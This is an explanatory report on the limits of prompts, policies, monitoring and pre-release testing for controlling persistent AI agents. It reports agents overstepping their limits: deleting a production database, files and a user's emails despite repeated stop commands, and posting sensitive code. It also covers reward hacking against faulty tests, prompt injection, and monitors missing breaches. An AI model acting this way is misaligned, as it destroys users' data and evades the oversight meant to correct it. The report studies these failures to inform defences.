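# Limits of prompts, policies, monitoring and pre-release evaluation in controlling persistent AI agents

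## Persistent AI agents and the four usual controls

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, a program that reads and produces text, to choose and carry out a series of actions with tools such as email, databases or a web browser. A persistent agent runs for a long time or over many sessions and keeps memory, files or other state. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare reports. To control these agents, companies mostly use some mix of four methods, which are prompt instructions, written or coded policies, monitoring, and tests before release. How much these methods can guarantee is an open question once an agent can change real accounts and data with nobody watching each step.

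### How an agent works

A small firm might give an AI assistant access to its support inbox and customer database. The assistant's language model can only read and write text. Everything else comes from the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop.

A customer writes that the firm has charged her twice. The harness assembles a block of text for the model: the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, any notes from earlier sessions, and the customer's message. The model responds with a request to look up her account. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The text now includes both charges, and the model responds with a request to email the customer. The harness sends the email. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message instead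 of another tool request, or until the harness stops it. The full record of the steps is the agent's trajectory. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call it the execution path, and they have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

The model doesn't access the database directly. It sends a request to the harness, and other software can refuse the request before the harness acts on it. The text the model reads is harder to control. The firm's instructions and a stranger's email both appear in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. If the email includes a request for the customer list, the model may wrongly treat it as an instruction, a failure that engineers call prompt injection. When a long job fills the window, many harnesses shorten the older text to make room (compaction), which can drop an instruction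 the firm was relying on.

Definitions of an agent vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, because tools can be observed. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treats being an agent as a matter of degree, measured by how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Thinking in degrees is useful here because persistence, adaptation and operational power add to the risk in different ways, and an agent can be high in one and low in another.

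### Persistence, adaptation and operational power

Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, distinguishes two forms of persistence. In long-running execution, a process continues for hours or days and may call the model thousands of times. In persistent agency, the agent has an identity and a memory that outlive any single task. The firm's assistant could have either without the other. It might spend a night working through 5,000 old tickets and then forget them all, or work for a minute at a time and keep notes on every customer for years. Osmani notes that real systems tend to blur the two. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, emphasize what persists between tasks, namely a workspace of files, applications and databases, and "skills", which are reusable procedures for particular kinds of job.

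Shavit and colleagues pointed out that even rare errors can make failure likely over a long sequence of steps. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one error per thousand steps, that is about 1% over ten steps and 63% over a thousand. Real errors are not independent, and agents catch some of their own, so the formula illustrates the problem but doesn't predict actual failure rates. Memory adds a separate danger, because a false note about a customer can affect every later session that uses it.

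Adaptation is the ability to change course in response to circumstances or experience. If a database lookup fails, an adaptable assistant may search the inbox for an old invoice. This ability is much of the reason to use an agent, but an agent can also use it to get around a restriction. Shavit and colleagues imagined an agent that lacks permission for some action but is allowed to send email, so it persuades a person by email to take the action for it. An agent that saves notes and procedures also adapts from one task to the next, so its behaviour can drift away from what its testers saw.

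Operational power is the access and permissions people grant an agent that let it change things in the world, such as deleting data or spending money. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent operates even when its capabilities are fixed, and the same reasoning applies to permissions. For example, a model that misreads an email may only produce a bad summary if it has read-only access to the customer database, but could destroy the firm's records if it has permission to erase them. Power therefore has the most effect on how large a harm could be, while persistence and adaptation have more effect on how often something goes wrong and how surprising it is. An agent oversteps when it does something its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) did not authorise, whether or not harm follows.

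### Five differences from ordinary software

Firms controlled software long before there were agents, with access rights, audits and tests. Kaptein and colleagues argue that those methods assumed predictable programs, and they name five properties that break the assumption:

1. Behaviour varies. The assistant may handle the same complaint differently on two runs, so there is no single behaviour to verify in advance.
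2. The agent picks its tools at run time, along with their order and inputs. An ordinary workflow program calls a fixed sequence.
3. Paths vary in length, and with them the number of decisions that a control has to cover.
4. Agents that can run code can modify themselves. An assistant might write its own small function for sending email and so bypass the email tool that the firm supervises.
5. Agents interact. One may delegate work to another, receive results back or share a workspace with it, and a breach can arise between them although each stayed within its own permissions.

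They illustrate interaction with a bank whose rules keep its advisers' confidential deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent does only what it is permitted to do, yet information about the deal may have reached the trading side.

Three items on the list (varying behaviour, run-time choice of tools and varying length) follow from letting a model pick the next step. Kaptein and colleagues treat self-modification as an emerging concern because, when they wrote in March 2026, most agents in companies could not run code freely. That reason doesn't apply to coding agents, and software engineering already accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so it gives reasons to expect problems but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

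### How widely and how long agents run

Figures on agent "hours" measure different things. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation group METR, rates an agent by the length of task it can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The agent's own running time may be far shorter. Neither number shows how long the agent worked without human help.

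Most runs were short in early 2026. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked in each turn before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025, though that figure then fell somewhat.

Heavy users delegate much more work to agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated those task lengths, so they are rough. Inside OpenAI, users at the 99th percentile were regularly generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day in June, spread over many agents in parallel. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's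 research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that growth rate on the researchers' usage, valued at the prices outside customers pay.

It is harder to measure how much of this happens unattended. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but we can't tell from an interruption rate whether users stepped in when it mattered.

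Anthropic estimated that, across the wider range of agents customers build on its models, 73% of tool calls had a human involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% were irreversible. These estimates rely on Claude's own classification of single calls, which leaves out how calls combine. Human involvement also fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. At OpenAI, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The agents do better alone on shorter work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

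Other companies are more cautious. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. In June, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) described a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technologists, which showed use rising sharply while most employers still limited what agents could do alone. Confidence may also have dipped. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported that, among firms with autonomous agents, the share that let them change live systems based on automated tests alone, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The drop is large enough that a change in who answered may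 explain part of it. Early users of always-on agents told Fortune (2026) in February that the overnight autonomy was fragile and took a lot of work to manage.

### The four controls

Suppose the firm's main worry is that the assistant will email customer data to a stranger. A control can reduce how often the assistant tries this, detect it so that somebody finds out, or prevent the email from going out even when the model requests it. People often describe all three as "stopping" a bad action, which causes a lot of confusion.

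A prompt acts on the model's input. The firm can write in the system prompt that the assistant must never send customer data without approval, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that such an instruction makes an agent less likely to do so. But the prompt cannot enforce the instruction, so if the model requests the email anyway, the harness sends it.

A policy can be a written rule or a rule enforced by code. A written policy has an effect only through whoever applies it, and if the firm pastes it into the system prompt, it becomes another prompt. A permission rule is a policy that software enforces by allowing, blocking or asking about a kind of action. Denying an assistant permission to send email prevents it from sending any, provided it has no other route. But permission rules usually don't account for what the agent did earlier, so an assistant allowed to both read the database and send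 email has the permissions it needs to leak data.

A monitor reviews a record of what the agent has done or an action the agent proposes. It can be a person, a simple program or a second language model. If it reads the trajectory the next morning, it can detect the leak and perhaps limit the damage. If it can block the model's requests before the harness acts on them, it can prevent the leaks it recognises. With human approval, a rule determines when to ask and a person judges the proposed action. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with too many requests and too little time may approve them without proper scrutiny.

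Developers use pre-release tests to predict how an agent will behave. Testers run the agent on sample tasks, often in a sandbox (a computing environment meant to isolate its actions from everything else), and count how often it leaks data. The results affect the agent's later behaviour only when people use them to decide whether to release it, fix it first, or give it fewer permissions.

Different parties hold these controls. In an early account of shared responsibility, Shavit and colleagues divided it among the developer of the model, the deployer who builds a system on it, and the user. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to delegate them, so each can blame the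 others. Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

### What "sole means" claims

The claim at issue is that prompts, policies, monitoring and pre-release tests are insufficient as the only controls on persistent agents with operational power. One can accept this and still think them useful. Kaptein and colleagues, reviewing a similar set of mechanisms, conclude that "all are useful, none are complete", and Shavit and colleagues say much the same of their own seven recommended practices. OpenAI doesn't rely on the four alone either. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining sandboxing, blocking safeguards, monitoring and alignment, which means shaping the model itself to behave as intended.

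Showing that the four controls are inadequate requires showing that they fail in combination, because when a prompt fails or a monitor misses something, another control may catch it. Whether they are adequate also depends on the stakes. A prompt and a quick review may be enough for an assistant that only drafts replies for a person to send. They are less likely to be enough as the assistant gains permission to send replies itself, issue refunds and delete records while the office is empty.

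## The argument that the four controls cannot be enough

The case against relying only on prompts, policies, monitoring and pre-release tests has four premises:

1. None of the four controls, as people usually use them, makes a forbidden action impossible.
2. A persistent agent acts so often that even a small chance of failure per action matters.
3. Some harms are irreversible, or happen faster than anyone can react.
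4. The agent and its surroundings change after testing, so test results go out of date.

The conclusion is that if an agent has the power to do serious harm, the four controls leave a chance of such harm that grows with use. The agent's principal therefore needs another way to limit the damage. Some of the premises are weaker than others. Some permission rules do make actions impossible, so the start of the argument needs to be revised.

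### Whether any of the four makes an action impossible

Prompts and pre-release tests block nothing, and a monitor blocks at most the actions it recognises as bad.

Permission rules are a counterexample. A support assistant without email permission can't send email unless it has another route to the mail server. Kaptein and colleagues call this "genuine enforcement".

A narrower version of the argument still holds. People give agents operational power because they want some powerful actions done, so the rules have to allow those actions. An assistant that is allowed to issue refunds, for example, can issue one to the wrong customer. A rule can block a whole kind of action, but within the kinds it allows, the firm depends on the model's choices and on prompts and monitors to improve those choices or catch bad ones. This dependence grows as the firm delegates more useful work.

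### Permitted steps that add up to a breach

Kaptein and colleagues give this a formal version. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner. P is the path of steps the agent has completed so far, and s\* is its proposed next step. Σ is the state of the organisation, a shared record of facts such as which agents have read which data. The function outputs the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce each decision.

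Ordinary access control is a very simple case of this function. It outputs 0 if the kind of step is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 if it isn't. It doesn't use the path, the organisation's state or the content of the step. A prompt makes some paths more likely and others less, but it evaluates nothing, so it isn't a case of the function.

Suppose the assistant is allowed to read the customer database and send email. On Monday it emails a delivery company about a late parcel. On Tuesday it reads the whole customer table and then emails an outside address. Both emails are the same kind of step by the same agent, so access control has to allow both or block both. The emails differ in the path that led to them, which access control doesn't use.

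To tell them apart, Kaptein and colleagues suggest recording the sensitivity of the data each task has touched. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the policy divides the highest sensitivity so far by the top of the scale to get a score. If the customer table rates 8 out of 10, Monday's email scores 0 and Tuesday's scores 0.8. A policy engine, software that sits between the agent and its tools, then compares the score with thresholds the organisation has set and lets the email through, pauses it (for example, to ask a person) or blocks it.

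The claim that "no amount of prompting or access restriction can enforce" a policy that depends on earlier steps is overstated. The firm could enforce this policy by removing either permission, but that would also prevent Monday's harmless email, because access control cannot block one email and allow the other. A filter that scans outgoing messages might also catch Tuesday's leak if the email contained recognisable records, though it could miss a summary of them.

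The proposed engine's 0.8 is a severity rating, and nobody has shown that 80% of such emails are violations. The engine also combines its policies by the formula 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, so twenty policies that each output 0.05 give a total of 64%, which could block a step that no single policy would. Kaptein and colleagues list both as open problems. They also assume that the agent can't bypass the engine, an assumption that may fail if the agent can write and run code.

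The paper's point about access control follows from logic and needs no experiment, but it would take experiments to show how often agents turn permitted steps into a breach, and the paper reports none. Two of its three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu B.V., whose policy engine the paper presents as a reference implementation, so they have a commercial interest in persuading organisations that they need a policy engine.

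Other researchers have already built rules that use an agent's history. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that match patterns across several tool calls or check the order of events. Another approach is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. *SPA* (2026) describes a version that combines the labels of everything the model has read and checks each later tool call against the result, a check that would stop Tuesday's email.

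*APPA* (2026) identifies a drawback of this approach. If labels can only become stricter, an agent that has read one confidential record may be unable to finish ordinary work afterwards. An assistant that keeps its memory for years would presumably have this problem often, unless it could set the sensitive material aside. Still, these systems are policies enforced by code, so they are evidence against any claim that policies as such can't handle sequences, though not against the claim about policies "as people usually use them".

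### How small failure rates add up

If each action has a chance p of breaking a rule, independently of the others, then n actions all stay within the rules with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one breach:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% at about 690 actions and reaches 63% at 1,000. To keep that chance to 1% over 1,000 actions, the firm would need a failure rate of about 0.001% per action.

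Adding a second control helps, but the same formula applies to breaches that get past both. If a reviewer catches 99% of the breaches, the rate falls from one in 1,000 actions to one in 100,000, and the chance of at least one breach returns to 63% after 100,000 actions. This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. A misleading email that fools the agent may also fool a reviewer built on a similar model.

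The formula's weak point is its assumption that breaches are independent. If they aren't, a run of 1,000 actions still averages n × p = 1 breach, but the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if the agent misunderstands its whole task in one run out of a thousand and every action in that run is a breach, and 100% if every run includes one routine step that always breaks a rule. When breaches cluster, fewer runs contain one, which reduces the average damage if a single breach does all the harm. If each breach exposes one more customer, clustering leaves the average damage unchanged but concentrates it in a few very bad runs.

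Agents' mistakes seem to cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. After a wrong step, the next was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Some of that may reflect hard tasks, on which both steps were likely to fail anyway. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. Most of these were errors in doing the task, and oversteps may follow a different pattern.

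*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected jobs on simulated web services. Pass rates on the 20-job chains were 33 percentage points higher than the independence formula predicts, which is the product of the pass rates on the separate jobs. This somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because a chain often didn't require them to redo every earlier job. Many of the failures would have done little damage. On chains that at least one model passed, 77% of failing runs left the simulated system in the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer.

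It is also unclear whether the risk per step rises or falls as a run goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that data on how success falls with task length can't settle this without an assumption about how the early part of a long task compares with a short task. In the paper's experiment, giving the model the second half of a job as a new task, along with the correct intermediate result, brought its error rate back down to the short-task level. This suggests that splitting some long jobs into separate tasks could reduce errors, if someone can supply a correct intermediate result.

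Many agents can also fail for the same reason. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents wrote code that was checked by a faulty test, and their instructions forbade them to write code that passed it. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) broke it. A firm that put such a sentence in a shared system prompt could raise the failure rate of all its agents at once.

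The average number of breaches, n × p, is a more dependable guide than the 63% because it doesn't require failures to be independent. If a firm doubles its agents' work and halves their failure rate, it should expect as many breaches as before.

### Harm that is too fast to stop or impossible to undo

The founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for rental businesses, said a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent did this with a single request to the company's hosting provider, and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Someone who took five minutes to respond to an alert would have been too late to stop the deletion. Because there was only one request, a monitor that reviews completed actions would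 have had no earlier deletion to react to. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, so the case is better evidence of how quickly an agent can do damage than of permanent loss.

Other reports describe similar accidents. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Journalists pick such cases because they are dramatic, so the cases are weak evidence of how often these accidents happen.

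Rahman and colleagues found destructive actions even in runs that counted as successes. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of experiment data from weeks of computing. The project built correctly, so the run passed. A test that scores only the final result would not have detected the damage.

Restoring the agent to an earlier state often doesn't help either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. It renamed its own administrator account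 "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would not change the account's name back. A reset can also add to the harm, because some restored agents repeat actions they had already completed, including payments.

A low failure rate may be acceptable where people can easily undo the result. If one in a thousand support tickets gets the wrong label and a clerk can fix it in a minute, the firm has little reason to pay for stronger controls. Most agent actions may be like this, since Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible. At that rate, about eight in 1,000 actions would be irreversible. If each has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of an irreversible breach is about 0.8%, far below the 63% chance of at least one breach across all 1,000 actions.

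This serious objection defeats the argument in many small deployments, but it is weaker in large ones. A firm with a hundred such runs a day would take 800 irreversible actions and, on the same assumptions, have a 55% daily chance of getting at least one wrong. The calculation also assumes that irreversible actions fail no more often than others, which nobody has established. The 0.8% leaves out harm that builds up over several calls, and lasting harm from reversible actions that nobody notices in time to undo.

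### Changes after testing

Even a perfect test applies only to the agent and setting that the testers examined. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report, gets approval and queues it for sending. If the recipient's contact details change or the reviewer withdraws approval before the report is sent, the earlier permission no longer covers sending it. If the assistant has delegated part of the work, the second agent may continue with a plan that the first has dropped. An action that was acceptable when the assistant planned it may therefore be a breach by the time it happens, even though neither model has changed.

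Rules can have the same weakness. One example policy from Kaptein and colleagues blocks a high-risk agent from acting outside the organisation unless a human approval appears somewhere in its path. As written, the policy would let approval for one email also cover the next email in the same task. A safer version would tie each approval to a particular message and recipient, and check it again just before sending.

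Changes to the agent itself are sometimes easy to detect. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's definition and comparing it with the running version at the start of each task. This would reveal a revised prompt or an added tool, but not a wrong entry in the address book the agent reads.

Firms can retest an agent, as they do ordinary software, and this helps. But an agent that works every night in a changing inbox will always meet some situations that arise after its latest test, so the firm still has to decide how much harm the agent could do in them.

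### Whether anyone relies on the four alone

Serious developers also isolate their agents and train them to behave well, so a critic could call this argument a straw man. OpenAI, for example, combines all of these measures. The objection is weaker for the products people use. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026 and compared them with 21 systems, mostly from research papers. Four of the five asked the user to approve actions at least sometimes. When they didn't ask, they tended to rely on a language model to review actions, often giving the user little control.

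The Claude chatbot had a "Blocked" setting, the kind of rule that can make an action impossible. It also had a "Needs approval" setting, but under it the chatbot once created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had inferred permission from the user's request. ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser for which Michael and Roesner found no permission settings, and it freely opened Gmail there. Users could therefore set mostly approvals and simple permission rules, all of which fall within the four controls. However, Michael and Roesner studied the products from the outside and could not see what else the companies do internally.

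Anthropic also found that a fifth of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with no visible safeguard, though some of these agents may have had safeguards that the company couldn't see. The straw-man objection is therefore stronger when applied to the leading developers than when applied to everyone who deploys their models.

The opposite objection is that the claim is trivial, because no control is sufficient alone. Agents sometimes escape from sandboxes, and backups fail. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* similarly notes that a well-trained model "can still be exploited through a poorly configured harness" or an overly permissive tool. If the argument showed only that the four controls are imperfect, it would also apply to any control a firm might add.

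The argument matters because the possible loss is large. Better prompts, reviewers and tests make a breach less likely, but they don't limit the damage one breach can do. A spending cap does, and so does a backup the agent cannot delete. With the same agent and the same chance of error, PocketOS could have lost much less if its backups had been out of the agent's reach.

A spending cap enforced by software is itself a coded policy, so whether the four controls are enough depends partly on what counts as a policy. If policies include caps, history-based rules and strict limits on access, the four controls may be enough for many agents, and the argument becomes a case for writing much better policies. If policies are what most deployments had in 2026, a list of allowed tools and a request for approval, the argument is strong for any agent that can do expensive and permanent damage. Experts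 do not seem to think the better policies are fully developed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and specialists and ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's priorities, although some of its authors work for companies that sell security testing or agent monitoring.

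## Prompts as a control

A prompt is the easiest control to add. If the small firm wants its assistant to stop emailing customer data, someone can add a sentence to the system prompt in under a minute. Prompts can also express limits for which no setting exists, such as "don't refund a damaged item unless the customer has sent a photo". Agents usually follow such instructions, so it matters how often and when they don't.

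### Why an instruction doesn't bind a model

At each step, a language model uses all the text in its context window to calculate the probability of each possible continuation, and the software running it picks one. Adding "never send customer data without approval" to the prompt changes those probabilities. Because developers train models to follow instructions, the model usually becomes less likely to generate a request to email out the customer list, often much less likely, but nothing in the calculation forces the probability to zero. A permission rule works outside the calculation, so it can block the request even if the model generates it.

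Everything else in x also affects the probability. The assistant's window may hold an instruction to settle complaints quickly, a customer's plea for an exception and several hours of tool results, and any of these can make the assistant less likely to follow the rule. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than other text, but this training also only shifts probabilities. Length seems to be a problem in itself. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites evidence that models make less use of material in the middle of a long window, and that rules against doing something weaken as a conversation grows, even when they are still in the window.

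Instructions can also be ambiguous, and better obedience won't settle disagreements about what they permit. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes a test in which a performer asks an AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human judge thought this went beyond the request, but a language model judging the same run did not. For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse in each of 156 short scenarios. All three gave the same answer in only 79.

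### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case of a failed prompt comes from Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta. In February 2026 she connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. She told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about the incident.

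A screenshot from Meta's safety director shows that she sent the agent four messages in four minutes. She asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and then typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to discard everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she lost hundreds of emails.

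Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that compaction lost her instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox, which fits this account. But she also wrote that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and that she might have missed one. A leftover instruction could have conflicted with hers. The loss of her first instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent carried on after the later ones. Perhaps the harness didn't pass them to the model in time, or the model gave them too little weight. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* accordingly records the lost instruction as Yue's account.

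When she complained, the agent replied that it had saved the need for approval to its memory as a hard rule. A rule in memory is more text for the context window, so it has the same weakness as the instruction it replaces. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that her first post had close to 10 million views by early March. That figure doesn't show how common such cases are.

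### What compaction removes

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Yue's explanation by setting up a similar situation. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to review an inbox and suggest deletions without deleting anything. When the text passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the harness replaced it with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion.

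The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). This is good evidence that compaction can cause what Yue described, although the sessions weren't fully independent because they came from 20 random seeds and five follow-up messages.

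In a second version, the first message after compaction repeated the rule. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, even though the rule was near the end of the context window. The summary was the same as before, and in at least one case it had changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam. Restoring a lost rule therefore helps a lot, but the rest of the summary can still lead the agent to break it.

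Wang and colleagues inserted 15 kinds of user constraint into long conversations and ran several compaction methods on them. On average, the methods kept 17% of the constraints. They did much better on short texts, keeping about 90% in one set of 10,000-token conversations. Many of the models tested were small, and most were older than the ones companies now use for long jobs.

Newer models lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rebuild an existing program from scratch. Three rules forbade copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping the original instead of writing new code. On average, the first compaction dropped about one of the three rules, and about two were gone by the tenth. In records of real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped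 instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

This happens because an agent can rediscover its progress by rereading the files it has written, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation. Compaction methods are designed to keep the work going, and they do that well. For the two models with the largest context windows, changing how often compaction happened made no measurable difference to task scores. A firm that checks only whether its agent finishes the job might therefore not notice that the agent has lost the firm's rules.

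Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping constraints out of the text that gets rewritten. Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the user's constraints and attach them to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that rewriting causes more of the loss than shortening does. It points out that replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarizing on a set of coding tasks. Salle and colleagues note that both methods in that comparison kept the original task prompt, so no rule in it could be lost, which weakens the evidence. The idea still makes sense, because replacing an old search result with a placeholder leaves the user's words unchanged.

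The notes a persistent agent keeps between sessions can also give outside information authority it never had. The assistant might read in a supplier's email that small invoices need no approval, and later find this recorded in its notes as the firm's own policy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this "authority collapse" and reports that it occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

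### How often agents overstep: AuthorizationBench

Prompts can fail for reasons other than compaction. Zhang and colleagues' AuthorizationBench tests more broadly whether agents stay within their instructions when nothing else restrains them.

The researchers began with 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, drawn from news reports, online forums, research papers and legal or policy documents. For each case, they recorded what the principal had asked for, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions fell outside the request. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation to produce 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, health care and software.

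In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a code error and allows it to consult a forum. In one run, the agent posted sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account, then reported the correct fix. An ordinary coding test would count this run as a success, but AuthorizationBench counts it as both a completed task and an overstep.

The agents worked in a sandbox where the unauthorised action was technically possible. A simulated user replied only when an agent contacted it, approving what the instruction covered and refusing anything else. Zhang and colleagues ran every task on four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 trajectories. A language model judged each trajectory, and its verdict on overstepping matched a human reviewer's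 in 97 of a sample of 100.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of trajectories. Across the 24 configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness. Agents completed 92.2% of tasks and overstepped in 19.1% of those. There was no correlation across configurations between completing tasks and overstepping.

More reasoning made no overall difference either, with agents overstepping in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But the effect varied by model. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning seems able to help a model notice a boundary or find a justification for crossing it, though we can't tell from the experiment which happened.

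Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of temptation. One version contained malicious text from a third party, and the other contained an ordinary pressure, such as a vague request, an expired instruction still in memory, or a proper procedure that took more steps than an improper shortcut. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% with malicious text. Part of the reason may be that developers have put a lot of work into making models resist malicious instructions. The size of the gap also depends on which pressures the researchers chose. Every task contained a temptation, so the figures don't show how often the agents would overstep without one.

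In 91 pairs that differed in whether the action was directly harmful, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it was and 20.8% where it wasn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). A cruder test that treats every run as independent gives p = 0.002, but each pair accounts for 24 runs of the same scenario, so the first test is the right one. Agents may be slightly more careful when an overstep would do direct harm, but these results don't establish it.

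Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. It doesn't show that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easy to see. An instruction to ask first is also of little use if the agent contacts the user only after its first overstep, as happened in 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user.

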